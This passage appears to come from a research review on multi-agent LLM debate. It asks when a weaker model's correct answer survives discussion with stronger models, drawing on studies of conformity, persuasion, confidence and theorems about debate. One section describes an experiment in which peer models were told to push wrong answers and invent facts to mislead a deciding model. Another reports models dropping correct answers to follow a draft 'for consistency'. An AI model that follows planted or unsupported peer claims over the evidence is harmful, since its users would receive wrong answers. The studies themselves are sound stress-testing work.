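The figures for the two stronger models are more useful because they bear on conversion. In the example, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have to leave the wrong majority to adopt its weaker teammate's answer. Its rate of 34.4% probably understates how often it does so when a teammate is right, because a character can have any of three roles. In some of these rounds the dissenter was also wrong, and in others there may have been no dissenter. On the other hand, some agents probably found the right role without help.

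Wu and colleagues found that agents in the minority kept a right answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one. They interpret this as a bias towards an agent's first answer, which helps agents that started right and hurts those that started wrong. The comparison combines strong and weak dissenters, so it does not show how often the weaker model kept a right answer.

Neither strong nor weak dissent had a statistically significant effect on final accuracy, although both were associated with less agreement during the debate. The analysis pools right and wrong dissent, so the benefit of right dissent could cancel the harm of wrong dissent. The result therefore doesn't show that weak dissenters are harmless or useless.

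One result is weak evidence that good arguments from a weaker model persuade its teammates. Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct solution and had it grade the agents' arguments. On puzzles with eight characters, when GPT-4.1-mini gave a sound argument, its teammates finished the round with the right answer 93% of the time, compared with 80% when the stronger GPT-5-mini gave one. But GPT-4.1-mini's teammates included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was more likely to be right anyway, and the percentages include teammates that were already right before they read the argument.

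Debate raised accuracy far more in these puzzles than in Wynn and colleagues' tests. The share of puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. Every discussion also gave each agent another attempt at the whole puzzle, so persuasion may account for only part of the gain.

Batra and colleagues compared debate among identical copies of a model with a reflection-only control, in which the copies reconsidered their answers alone. In cases where the majority started out wrong, the whole group agreed on that wrong answer after debate 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama. When the copies reconsidered alone, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. So a right answer in the minority would often have disappeared without discussion, but discussion made this considerably more likely. Some of these groups may have had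 no right member to begin with, so the 76% figure doesn't measure how often right dissenters gave in.

### What recent studies count instead

No study of current models seems to report what happens in weak-right cases alone. Several come close, but each counts something slightly different.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, have perhaps the most suitable data. They formed ten pairs from seven models, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3, and built each team from two copies of the weaker model and one of the stronger. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, then chose the team's answer by majority vote. Xu and colleagues also recorded what each model answered alone. When the two models' own answers differed and the team adopted one of them, the researchers credited the model that gave it with "influence".

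The stronger model had substantially less influence when it spoke last than when it spoke first, and the team was less accurate. Speaking first therefore helped the weaker models' answers to prevail, but apparently it helped their wrong answers more than their right ones. Influence, like dominance, does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues know both models' independent answers, the team's answer and the correct one, so they could sort the same debates by which model was right. This would show how often the weaker model's right answer prevails for ten pairs of models, although only when weaker models hold two of the three votes, not when a weaker model dissents alone.

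Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, define a "harmful conformity rate" as the share of right minority answers that change to match a wrong majority. One minus this rate is very close to retention. But the minority need not be weaker, and their main comparison uses only one model, Qwen3-8B.

Other studies look only at questions the team got wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna examined 238 arithmetic questions that a team of ten copies of Ministral, a small model from Mistral, got wrong after three rounds. In about half of them, at least one copy had been right in the first round, so right answers do often get lost. But the figure doesn't show how often a right minority loses, because it leaves out every question on which a right minority won.

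*From Debate to Decision* (2026) instead counts only questions on which the agents initially disagreed, which is a better denominator. The agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 14.2% of these questions after one round and 23.9% after three. Here too, the figures include questions that no agent had answered correctly. They also leave out groups that settled on a wrong answer by majority while one member still held the right one, so that member's retention is perfect even though its answer did not prevail.

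## Why does the weaker model give way?

A weaker model may drop a right answer because the stronger model gave a better argument. It may also have deferred to the stronger model's reputation for accuracy, copied the other answer just because it was in the context, or had low confidence in its own answer from the start. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, hiding the models' names helps only if the weaker model is deferring to reputation.

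No experiment seems to compare all four explanations in cases where the weaker model is right and the stronger one is wrong. But several experiments each isolate one explanation by changing a single feature of what the model reads.

### An answer with nobody behind it

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested whether models abandon right answers even when no other model is present. They asked six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions. They then inserted the line "The answer is X" six times without naming a source, where X was the wrong option the model had rated most likely, and asked again. Of the initially right answers, 66.5% became wrong, compared with 10.3% when they only asked the models to double-check.

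Part of the 66.5% reflects disturbance rather than persuasion. Six neutral reminders, such as a request to review the question carefully, turned 19.7% of right answers wrong, and six lines asserting the *right* answer turned 25.7% wrong. The wrong assertion itself still accounts for at least 40 percentage points. Its effect was about the same when the researchers reworded each line (65.9%) and only slightly smaller when they picked the wrong option at random (60.7%). Asserting an option that did not exist, such as E when the list stopped at D, had little effect (15.2%).

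The effect looks smaller outside multiple choice. When two of the models answered without seeing any options, the unattributed assertions turned 75.4% of right answers wrong, but asking the models to double-check turned about 49% wrong. The assertions therefore added only 26.5 points.

These models also had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning, which probably makes copying more likely. Within the Qwen family, the rate of giving way rose with model size, from 62.1% for the smallest model to 91.8% for the largest.

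Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic case in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. In a one-way handoff, one model passes a draft answer to a second model, which also has the evidence it needs, such as encyclopedia passages or the layout of a database. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote the draft, which included reasons for the answer. The researchers compared the second model's answers when it saw the draft and when it didn't. In some tests, they also rewrote the draft to reach the opposite conclusion.

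Five receiving models each worked through five sets of questions. Without the draft, they answered 2,667 questions correctly in at least two of three attempts. With the draft, they got 297 of those wrong (11.1%). In the worst of the 25 combinations of model and question set, the figure was 32%. Gong and colleagues checked 82 of these errors and found that in 77 of them (94%), the receiver had given the draft's wrong answer. If the draft had merely distracted the receivers, their errors would have been more varied.

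Changing the draft's conclusion changed the receivers' answers. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages. On those questions where the draft was right, the receivers' accuracy was 90.8% without the draft, 96.0% with it and 57.0% with a version rewritten to reach a wrong conclusion.

The losses come from seeing the draft, not from taking a second look at the question. In one control, GPT-4o-mini reviewed its answers to 400 questions both with and without the draft. Where the draft was wrong, the model was right only without it on 34 questions and right only with it on 5. Whether the receiver had answered the question before seeing the draft made no difference. Debates also begin with independent answers, so that step alone probably does little to protect a right answer.

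The receivers in these experiments were mostly stronger than the model that wrote the drafts. Across four of the question sets, Kimi K2.6 reliably solved 72% of the questions without a draft, and GPT-4o-mini solved 57%. When given GPT-4o-mini's drafts, Kimi lost 17% of its right answers and GPT-4o-mini lost 12%. The 32% figure also came from Kimi, on questions that ask for a database query. The order reversed in a separate test on HotpotQA that used only wrong drafts, where GPT-4o-mini lost 27% of its right answers and Kimi lost 4%. So a model can lose a right answer after seeing a weaker model's draft, and greater ability protects against this on some tasks but not on others.

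If a wrong draft does harm just by being there, a designer might try to delete it. But right drafts help, so deletion pays only with a good enough error detector. On the database questions, deleting a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, and deleting a right one lowered it by 20.7. If a share *p* of the drafts that the detector flags are really wrong, deleting them helps only when

10.9*p* > 20.7(1 − *p*),

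so *p*, the detector's precision, must be above about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions that combine several facts, deleting a wrong draft gained only 1.7 points and deleting a right one cost 25.4, so the break-even precision was 94%. Gong and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector. Its precision was 92% on the database questions, where deletion raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA its precision was 35%, and accuracy slipped from 74.2% to 73.0%.

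### Better arguments

A stronger model may also win because it argues better. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one deciding model and five peers. The deciding model read each peer's answer and one-sentence reason, then chose an answer. The researchers told some peers to argue for a particular wrong option, inventing facts if necessary, while the rest answered honestly. The deciding model saw its peers only as numbered agents, so it could recognise a more capable peer only by what that peer wrote.

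The table shows the deciding model's accuracy, in per cent, when three of the five peers were misleading. The models were Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, which have 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Task | 7B decides, 7B misleads | 7B decides, 14B misleads | 14B decides, 7B misleads | 14B decides, 14B misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test social bias (BBQ) | 75.0 | 69.7 | 78.9 | 69.4 |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 29.9 | 22.6 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
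| Deciding whether a task needs a tool | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.0 | 8.8 |
| Choosing the right tool | 69.5 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 58.7 |

The larger model misled more effectively in every row, by 5 to 30 points. With only one misleading peer, the difference was usually small. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the 7B model scored 38.8% against a 7B misleader and 37.6% against a 14B one. So the quality of the arguments seems to matter most when several peers push the same wrong answer, as when a weak model faces two stronger ones that share a mistake.

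But these peers were told to argue for wrong answers, whereas a stronger model in a weak-right case is sincerely mistaken. It could be more persuasive than they were, because a real mistake is usually tempting, while the peers had to defend the option listed just after the right one, however implausible. It could also be less persuasive, because it has no instruction to invent authorities. The 7B peers may have disobeyed their instructions more often than the 14B peers, which would exaggerate the 14B peers' advantage. The deciding model never recorded an answer of its own, and its prompt told it to choose based on the peers' responses, so the results show lost accuracy, not how often a model abandoned a right answer.

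The more capable model was also not always the more persuasive one. Three GPT-4o misleaders reduced the 7B model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 25.2%, a smaller drop than three copies of the 14B Qwen caused. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily persuaded by arguments from its own model family.

Longer arguments could also lower accuracy, even when they came from a single misleading peer. When the researchers lengthened the peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the 14B model's accuracy fell by about 10 points on the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer, and by less than 3 points on MMLU-Pro. In one of these BBQ questions, a man at a crisis centre has recently started getting counselling, and a woman there, an experienced therapist, is able to help. The model had to say who provides counselling. After reading a five-sentence argument that the text was inconclusive,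 it chose "not enough information", although other peers had given the right answer. Longer arguments usually contain more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two persuaded the model.

Batra and colleagues measured separately how much a peer's answer and its reasoning shifted the odds between the reader's earlier answer and the peer's. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds in favour of the peer's answer by about 1.8 on average, and the reasoning without its final line multiplied them by about 3.7. They attribute 69% of the message's influence to the reasoning for Qwen and 60% for Gemma.

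But reasoning usually reveals the answer it leads to, even without the final line. Gong and colleagues instead took drafts that reached the right answer and changed only the final line and at most one sentence that stated the conclusion. The rest of the reasoning still supported the right answer. The table shows how many questions the receiver answered correctly by itself but got wrong because of this change.

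| Receiving model | LBMusique (multi-step questions) | HotpotQA | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 48 | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 |

At least some models can therefore follow a stated answer even when it conflicts with the reasoning printed just above it. This rarely happened with Kimi, the strongest of the three, and almost never on database queries.

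Receivers do use a draft's reasoning, though, so a capable model's wrong draft may help or hurt them depending on whether they could have solved the question alone. When Kimi wrote the drafts for LBMusique, even its wrong ones raised accuracy by 19.1 points on questions that the receiver could not solve alone. In most cases where they helped, the right answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning, although Kimi had concluded otherwise. On the 18 questions that the receiver could solve alone, Kimi's wrong drafts lowered accuracy by 22.8 points.

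### Decided before writing

Batra and colleagues also tested when a model changes its answer. They stopped each model after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written anything, and made it answer immediately. They compared this forced answer with the one it gave after writing out its reasoning. Among answers that changed during debate, the two matched in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. When the models reconsidered without peers, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%.

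So about half or more of the changed answers were in place before the model wrote any reasoning. It had already read its peers' arguments by then, so they could still have affected its answers. The answers could also still change. When the researchers inserted Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced answer, the gap between debating and reconsidering alone shrank from 43 points to 4.6. Neutral filler of the same length hardly changed the gap.

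The result does undermine the use of transcripts to explain why a model gave way. In an example from Gong and colleagues, DeepSeek was asked whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the US. The evidence described Wang as a Hong Kong-born American director and listed Richter's birthplace as Connecticut. DeepSeek answered "Richter" without a draft. After reading a draft that chose Wang, it wrote that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then adopted that answer "for consistency". In 97% of DeepSeek's cases of this kind, and all of Kimi's, the model cited the relevant evidence and still followed the draft.

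Hu and Qu asked their models to explain the changes that followed the unattributed lines. The explanation was about the content of the question in 95% of cases and mentioned that the model had reconsidered in only 1.4%.

### Knowing who is speaking

Gong and colleagues found no sign that labeling the draft as a teammate's mattered, although DeepSeek's "for consistency" sounds like deference to a teammate. They gave GPT-4o-mini wrong drafts on 64 HotpotQA questions that it could answer alone. It gave up 17 right answers when the prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, 16 when it named "an unverified tool" as the source and 18 when it gave no source. With no draft, the model lost one. When explicitly told to put the evidence ahead of the draft, it still gave up 16. The differences between labels were not significant for DeepSeek or Kimi either, though Kimi changed too few answers for a sensitive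 test.

Batra and colleagues, by contrast, found that how the source is described can matter a lot. They described a peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". The table shows how much each change in the description multiplied the odds in favour of the peer's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
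|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Strong track record instead of poor | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

In all three models, a peer's track record mattered more than its professional standing. A peer described as a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

The two findings are compatible because the labels carried different information. "Teammate" and "tool" name a kind of source without indicating how often it is right, and "unverified" is at most a vague warning. A track record on similar questions is directly relevant to whether the answer is correct. The readers also had different evidence. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the evidence could settle the question, while in Batra and colleagues' experiments, the reader had only its own earlier argument and the peer's.

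The studies also use different measures. Gong and colleagues counted only changed answers, so they would have missed a shift in probability that was too small to change the answer. For example, if a model gives its own answer a probability of 95% and the peer's 5%, multiplying the odds of the peer's answer by 1.8 raises its probability to about 9%, and the model keeps its own answer. For the same reason, the figures from Batra and colleagues do not show how many right answers a weaker model would give up if it learned that its opponent had a strong record.

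Credentials can still add some pressure. In Hu and Qu's experiment, an expert panel raised the rate from 66.5% to 79.4%. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Belief in Authority* that agents moved towards the judgments of peers with authoritative titles, even when the texts they were judging had no correct answer.

None of this suggests that reputation explains most of the yielding in ordinary debates. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), hiding who had given each answer changed accuracy by two points at most. Reputation probably matters more in a system that tells the weaker model how often its partner is right, because that was the most influential cue Batra and colleagues tested. The weaker model would probably keep fewer of its right answers when the stronger model is wrong, but it might still become more accurate overall, because cases where only the stronger model is right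 are more common.

Models give extra weight to what they take to be their own earlier answer, which can help a dissenter hold its position. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's response as the model's own previous response, without changing its wording, the odds in favour of that response rose by a factor of 2 to 4. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. A discussion format that does not clearly mark a model's own earlier answer may therefore make the model more likely to abandon a right one.

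### Being unsure

A model's confidence before the discussion predicts little about whether it will give way. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents that kept their answers began with an average stated confidence of 97.4 out of 100. Agents that kept their answer when reflecting alone, but adopted a peer's when shown only the answer, began at 96.7. An implicit measure of confidence gave 88.6 and 85.8 respectively, a small gap compared with the variation within each group.

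Hu and Qu measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to each option, so their results do not depend on how models describe their own confidence. Right answers with an initial probability below 90% changed to wrong ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for all right answers, so doubt made some difference. But even among right answers with a probability above 99%, between 52% and 70% changed to wrong ones.

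A model can also be unsure in the sense that it would answer differently if asked again, and this may matter more when only the weaker model is right. Gong and colleagues counted only questions that the receiver solved in at least two of three attempts, so their 11% figure is for fairly stable answers. Many of a weaker model's right answers depend more on luck. Researchers could test whether the weaker model gives up lucky answers more readily than reliable ones by asking it each question several times before the debate.

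Models in *CRAwDAD* were also more likely to change their answer when the opponent was more confident, but confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Qwen agents stated only 1.6 points more confidence, on a 100-point scale, when they were right than when they were wrong. On a hard arithmetic test, debating Ministral agents stated an average confidence of 98.1, but only 14.4% of their answers were right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, second-round confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with being right, but a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence.

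Agents' confidence also tends to rise during debate, and Pitre and colleagues found that it rose more when the final answer was wrong (10.5 points on average) than when it was right (5.5 points). Agents became more confident after switching to a new answer, even when they ended up wrong, and their confidence in wrong final answers averaged nearly 90%. High confidence at the end of a debate is therefore no sign that the weaker model was right to give way.

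## When does the stronger model change its mind?

Even if the weaker model keeps its right answer, a stronger model with the last word still has to adopt it. The stronger model also has to be selective about when it yields. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, it had to yield at least 3.9 times as often in weak-right cases as in strong-right ones, or 11 times as often if errors overlap. Most experiments on how models respond to correction use small open models and invented peers, so they are only a rough guide to how a leading model would respond to a cheap one.

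### Following right and wrong peers

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared how much right and wrong peers influence a model's answers. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then read the answers of six invented peers, who gave no reasons, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave either the right answer or the same wrong one.

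With six wrong peers, models changed 62.9% of their initially right answers to wrong ones, up from 15.6% at baseline. With six right peers, they corrected 51.5% of their initially wrong answers, a smaller increase from 32.7%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The choice of baseline exaggerates this difference. Half of the baseline peers already support the right answer, so replacing them all with wrong peers is a bigger change than replacing them all with right ones. Comparing the two unanimous groups directly gives 62.9% against 51.5%, and some of that gap probably arises because the questions a model gets wrong are harder. The models also differed greatly:

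| Model | Right answers lost to six wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Qwen almost always followed the group and Gemma seldom did, but neither was much more likely to follow right peers than wrong ones. A fairer comparison uses only answers that started out wrong. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of these initial answers changed to match it. The share was slightly lower when all six peers agreed on the right answer.

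Asking the models to think step by step did not make them more selective. It reduced harmful flips under six wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, and helpful flips under six right peers from 52.7% to 32.5%. The starting figures are slightly higher than before because they include runs in which one peer had a title such as "team leader". Asking the models to reflect on the whole conversation before giving a final answer reduced harmful flips to 41.2% and helpful flips to 33.4%. All four relative reductions are between 36% and 43%, so the ratio of helpful to harmful flips barely changed.

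Qu and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning, which stays in the conversation, makes it stick to its first answer. When models reasoned step by step, the share of initially wrong answers that they kept despite six correct peers rose from 27.4% to 50.3%. But the models also reasoned before their first answer, which may have prevented some easy mistakes and left harder ones for the peers to correct.

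### Can a model tell when to yield?

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) asks whether a model could use information about its own reliability to accept good influence and block bad influence. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers chose the reverse, and Qwen switched to their answer. To block that switch, a filter would have to detect that Qwen's first answer was right.

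Likewise, any change of answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so separating harmful changes from the rest means judging whether the first answer was right. (Hu's formula counts every other change as helpful, even one from a wrong answer to another wrong answer.) A filter that relies on the model's own signals can therefore be no better than those signals are at identifying its right answers.

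Hu measured this with AUROC, the chance that a signal, such as the model's confidence, ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six families of models. Scores did not rise steadily as models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, so a stronger model may not be much better at knowing when it is wrong. Combining several signals did not help. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than chance.

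Hu also tried to change the behaviour by shifting a model's internal activity along a direction that tracks whether its answers are right. Moderate shifts changed how often the model switched answers, but harmful and helpful switches rose and fell together.

An AUROC of 0.8 still helps, but how much depends on how the models' errors overlap. Suppose the stronger model's confidence has that AUROC, its confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and it yields only when its confidence is below some cutoff. In the 1,000-question example with independent errors, the model with the best cutoff yields in about 30% of the cases where only the weaker model is right and 4% of those where only the stronger one is, for a net gain of about nine right answers. With overlapping errors, the best cutoff gains less than one right answer.

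Hu's limit applies only to what the listener already knows. The peers in these experiments gave a count of votes, and sometimes their average confidence, but no arguments. An argument or a document can give the listener new information about whether its answer was right, so Hu recommends adding outside evidence or a separate checker before the model revises its answer. That advice follows more from the reasoning above than from the experiments. Their clearest practical result is that unanimous wrong peers caused about 2.2 times as many harmful flips as a divided group did.

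### Are a stronger model's mistakes deeper?

A stronger model may also be hard to correct because of the kind of mistakes it still makes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. These are misreadings of the problem or flaws in the logic, which the model is likely to repeat, rather than shallow slips in arithmetic, which a second look can catch.

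Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each model to check and correct its wrong solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Corrected in one attempt | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 29.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 26.8% | 67.9% |

In one attempt, DeepSeek corrected only 5 of its 30 errors, but 30 errors are too few to establish that it was worse at this than the others. The difference over three rounds is too large to be chance, but each model was correcting a different set of problems. DeepSeek's errors came from the hardest 6% of the test, while the weaker models' errors included many easier problems that they could solve on another try. Mistakes in the answer key would also matter more for DeepSeek. If the key were wrong on 2% of the problems, those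 mistakes could account for 10 of its 30 errors.

There is little evidence on depth itself. Calculation mistakes made up 22% of DeepSeek's errors and 62% of GPT-3.5's, but each model classified its own errors, and a model that cannot find its mistake is poor at classifying it.

Even if the hypothesis is true of self-correction, it may not apply to correction by a peer. A model that misreads a problem will probably misread it again, but a peer that read it properly can point out what the model missed. Weak-right cases also exclude problems that were too hard for the weaker model, so the stronger model's errors in these cases are probably shallower than its errors in general.

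Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested whether outside messages could change a model's answer. After a model answered a question from MMLU-Pro, it received three messages in turn, which argued for the right answer if the model had been wrong and for a plausible wrong answer if it had been right. The table shows the results for four of the nine models after the third message.

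| Model | Accuracy before the messages | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 85.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 96.4% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 85.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that more capable models can become stubborn, since GPT-4o accepted fewer corrections than Llama. But Qwen2-7B was just as stubborn and much less accurate. GPT-4o was also the most selective of the four models. It was 1.7 times as likely to accept a correction as to give up a right answer, while Llama was about equally likely to do either. Both ratios are far below the 3.9 in the earlier example.

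GPT-4o could correct its mistakes, at least when someone insisted on the right answer three times. The bigger problem is that it also readily accepts wrong answers.

Training can make a model more selective about which corrections it accepts. Tan and colleagues trained Llama on dialogues that rewarded it for accepting right corrections and rejecting wrong ones. After training, misleading messages made it abandon 14.0% of its right answers to safety questions, down from 94.2%, and it still accepted 70.3% of corrections, compared with 71.7% before. On MMLU-Pro, it still abandoned 73.5% of its right answers. The right answer to a safety question was always the safe option, so Llama may have learned to prefer safe answers without becoming better at judging arguments.

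### Answers that can be shown to be right

Research on human groups suggests that a lone correct member's chances of persuading the others depend on the kind of problem. In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out what makes an answer demonstrable, meaning that one person can show others that it is right. According to Levine and Smith's summary in *Group Cognition* (2013), the group must agree on a verbal or mathematical system for finding the answer and have enough information to deduce it. At least one member must know the answer, and the others must be able to recognise a correct solution. Algebra problems rank high on demonstrability and jury decisions rank low.

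When an answer is easy to demonstrate, one correct member is often enough to convince the group, which psychologists call "truth wins". When it is harder to demonstrate, the correct member usually needs at least one ally ("truth-supported wins").

An experiment by Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, isolates the role of checking. They gave people one of two puzzles that were about equally hard to solve, so that fewer than one in five succeeded at either. One asked for a closed loop that visits every point on a map once, and anyone can check a proposed loop by tracing it. The other asked for a winning move in a game played on a similar map, and checking a move means working through all the opponent's possible replies. Those who had failed then judged a right and a wrong solution:

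| Puzzle | Accepted the right solution | Accepted the wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loop (easy to check) | 88% | 6% |
| Game (hard to check) | 36% | 55% |

Nobody discussed or defended the solutions, so the difference came from how easily people could check them.

Discussion does not always help this much with logic problems. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports that human groups were only modestly better than individuals at judging syllogisms, a much smaller gain than earlier studies had found for the Wason selection task. In that task, people see one side of each of several cards and must decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back".

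### Mathematics, logic and facts

If demonstrability matters for models too, a weaker model's right answer should survive discussion more often in mathematics and logic than in matters of opinion or memory. Discussion seems to do less harm in mathematics. In Wynn and colleagues' tests of mixed teams, debate raised accuracy for four of the seven teams on GSM8K, two on MMLU and none on everyday-knowledge questions. Debate also helped the stronger model on the calculable questions in *CRAwDAD*. But these gains could come from extra attempts at the problem as well as from persuasion.

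Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the idea in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*. They had three small or medium-sized open models discuss several kinds of reasoning problem. When only one agent began with the best answer, that answer won in 25.2% of discussions on choosing the more plausible explanation of two observations, 34.4% on logic problems from a law-school entrance test and 48.4% on analogies. The order of the first two results fits the theory, but the number of options could also explain it. The explanation task had only two, so a lone right agent always faced two peers with the same wrong answer, while on the logic problems its peers could disagree with each other.

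Tak and colleagues also used variants of the Wason task. When one agent started out right, all three finished right in about half of the discussions, whether or not the other two had started with the same wrong answer. Starting with two right agents hardly raised that share. Tak and colleagues therefore place the models closer to "truth wins" than to "truth-supported wins". Even when all three agents started out right, at least one finished wrong in about 35% of discussions. A lack of support cannot explain those failures, which suggests that these models are unstable in discussion.

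When peers state only their answers, right answers seem to be no more persuasive on problems where they can be proved. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, six peers who gave the right answer corrected 45% of wrong answers on a test of logical deduction, 46% on science questions and 54% on questions about common misconceptions. The deduction problems can be worked out step by step, but none of the peers showed the steps.

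Facts are harder to demonstrate than calculations because a model that remembers a date correctly usually cannot derive it. No study here seems to compare how often a weaker model persuades a stronger one on calculation and on recall. A source that both models can read should make a fact easier to demonstrate, but Gong and colleagues found that models sometimes followed a wrong draft even when they had the relevant evidence.

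### What the dissenter's message needs

*The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* notes that in studies of human groups, the strength of a correct member's argument predicts whether the majority changes its mind, while the member's confidence and merely presenting the right answer do not. How often correct members demonstrate their solutions is less clear, because few studies had directly observed groups working when Aramovich and Larson (2013) reviewed the question in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*.

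Adding reasons is not enough to make a model change its answer. Tan and colleagues compared stating an answer alone with stating it and adding an argument. The figures below average their results on knowledge and safety questions.

| Message | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini: wrong answers corrected | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini: right answers lost | Seven open models: wrong answers corrected | Seven open models: right answers lost |
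|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.1% | 32.2% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| With a logical argument | 85.4% | 40.3% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| With evidence | 85.8% | 40.9% | 82.7% | 74.0% |

Logic and evidence made the two GPT models more likely to accept an answer, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. The open models responded at least as well to a bare assertion. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* found a similar pattern in 487 cases where agents kept their answer after reflecting alone and after seeing only their peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer once they saw the reasoning. Of these changes, 30% corrected a mistake, 34% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

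In Tan and colleagues' tests, another model wrote short persuasive arguments, often citing claims that the listener could not check. A better message would include a check that only a right answer passes. In the problem of the two party venues, the stronger model forgot the food at the first venue and answered 8 guests. The weaker model could reply, "You left out the $5 a guest. With 8 guests the venues cost $240 and $200. With 10, both cost $250." This reply identifies the mistake and shows that 10 guests makes the costs equal and 8 does not. It would also give the stronger model the new information that Hu argues it needs, but no study seems to have compared such a message with a bare answer when the weaker model is right.

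However, the weaker model must identify the right mistake. When Li gave models a hint about which step was wrong, based on their own guess, GPT-3.5 corrected 15.5% of its errors, compared with 26.8% without the hint, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 12.8%, compared with 29.1%. DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors with the hint and 5 without it, although Li states that hints hurt all three models. If the weaker model cannot find the stronger one's mistake, it may do better to show only that its own answer passes the test, though it may be unable to do so if it guessed the answer.

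## When can a correct minority turn a wrong group?

In a larger group, a model with the right answer has to persuade several others. Two theorems from 2025 seem to conflict on whether debate helps. According to one, debate leaves the agents no more likely to be right on average, while according to the other, debate beats a vote on the first answers as long as at least one agent starts with the right reasoning.

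### Two theorems about debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove the first theorem by modelling each agent as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, every agent adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer given, including its own.

Suppose five identical agents are modelled as urns, each with 3 balls for the right answer and 7 for wrong ones. Each agent answers by drawing a ball from its urn, then adds one matching ball for each of the five answers given. On average 1.5 of the five answers are right, so after one round each urn holds an average of 4.5 right balls out of 15, which is still 30%. Some debates drift towards the right answer and others away from it, but on average the drifts cancel out.

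Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use a different model of debate, in which each agent considers several ways of understanding the question and treats each response as evidence for one of them. In the problem of the two party venues, one understanding includes the food at the first venue and another leaves it out. Hu and colleagues prove that the agents are more likely to be right in the next round if at least one response clearly favours the correct understanding than if none does.

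A lone right answer also helps in the urn model. If one of the five answers is right, each urn ends the round with 4 right balls out of 15 (27%), compared with 3 out of 15 (20%) if none is. But even with one right answer, the agents' belief in it falls over the round, from 30% to 27%.

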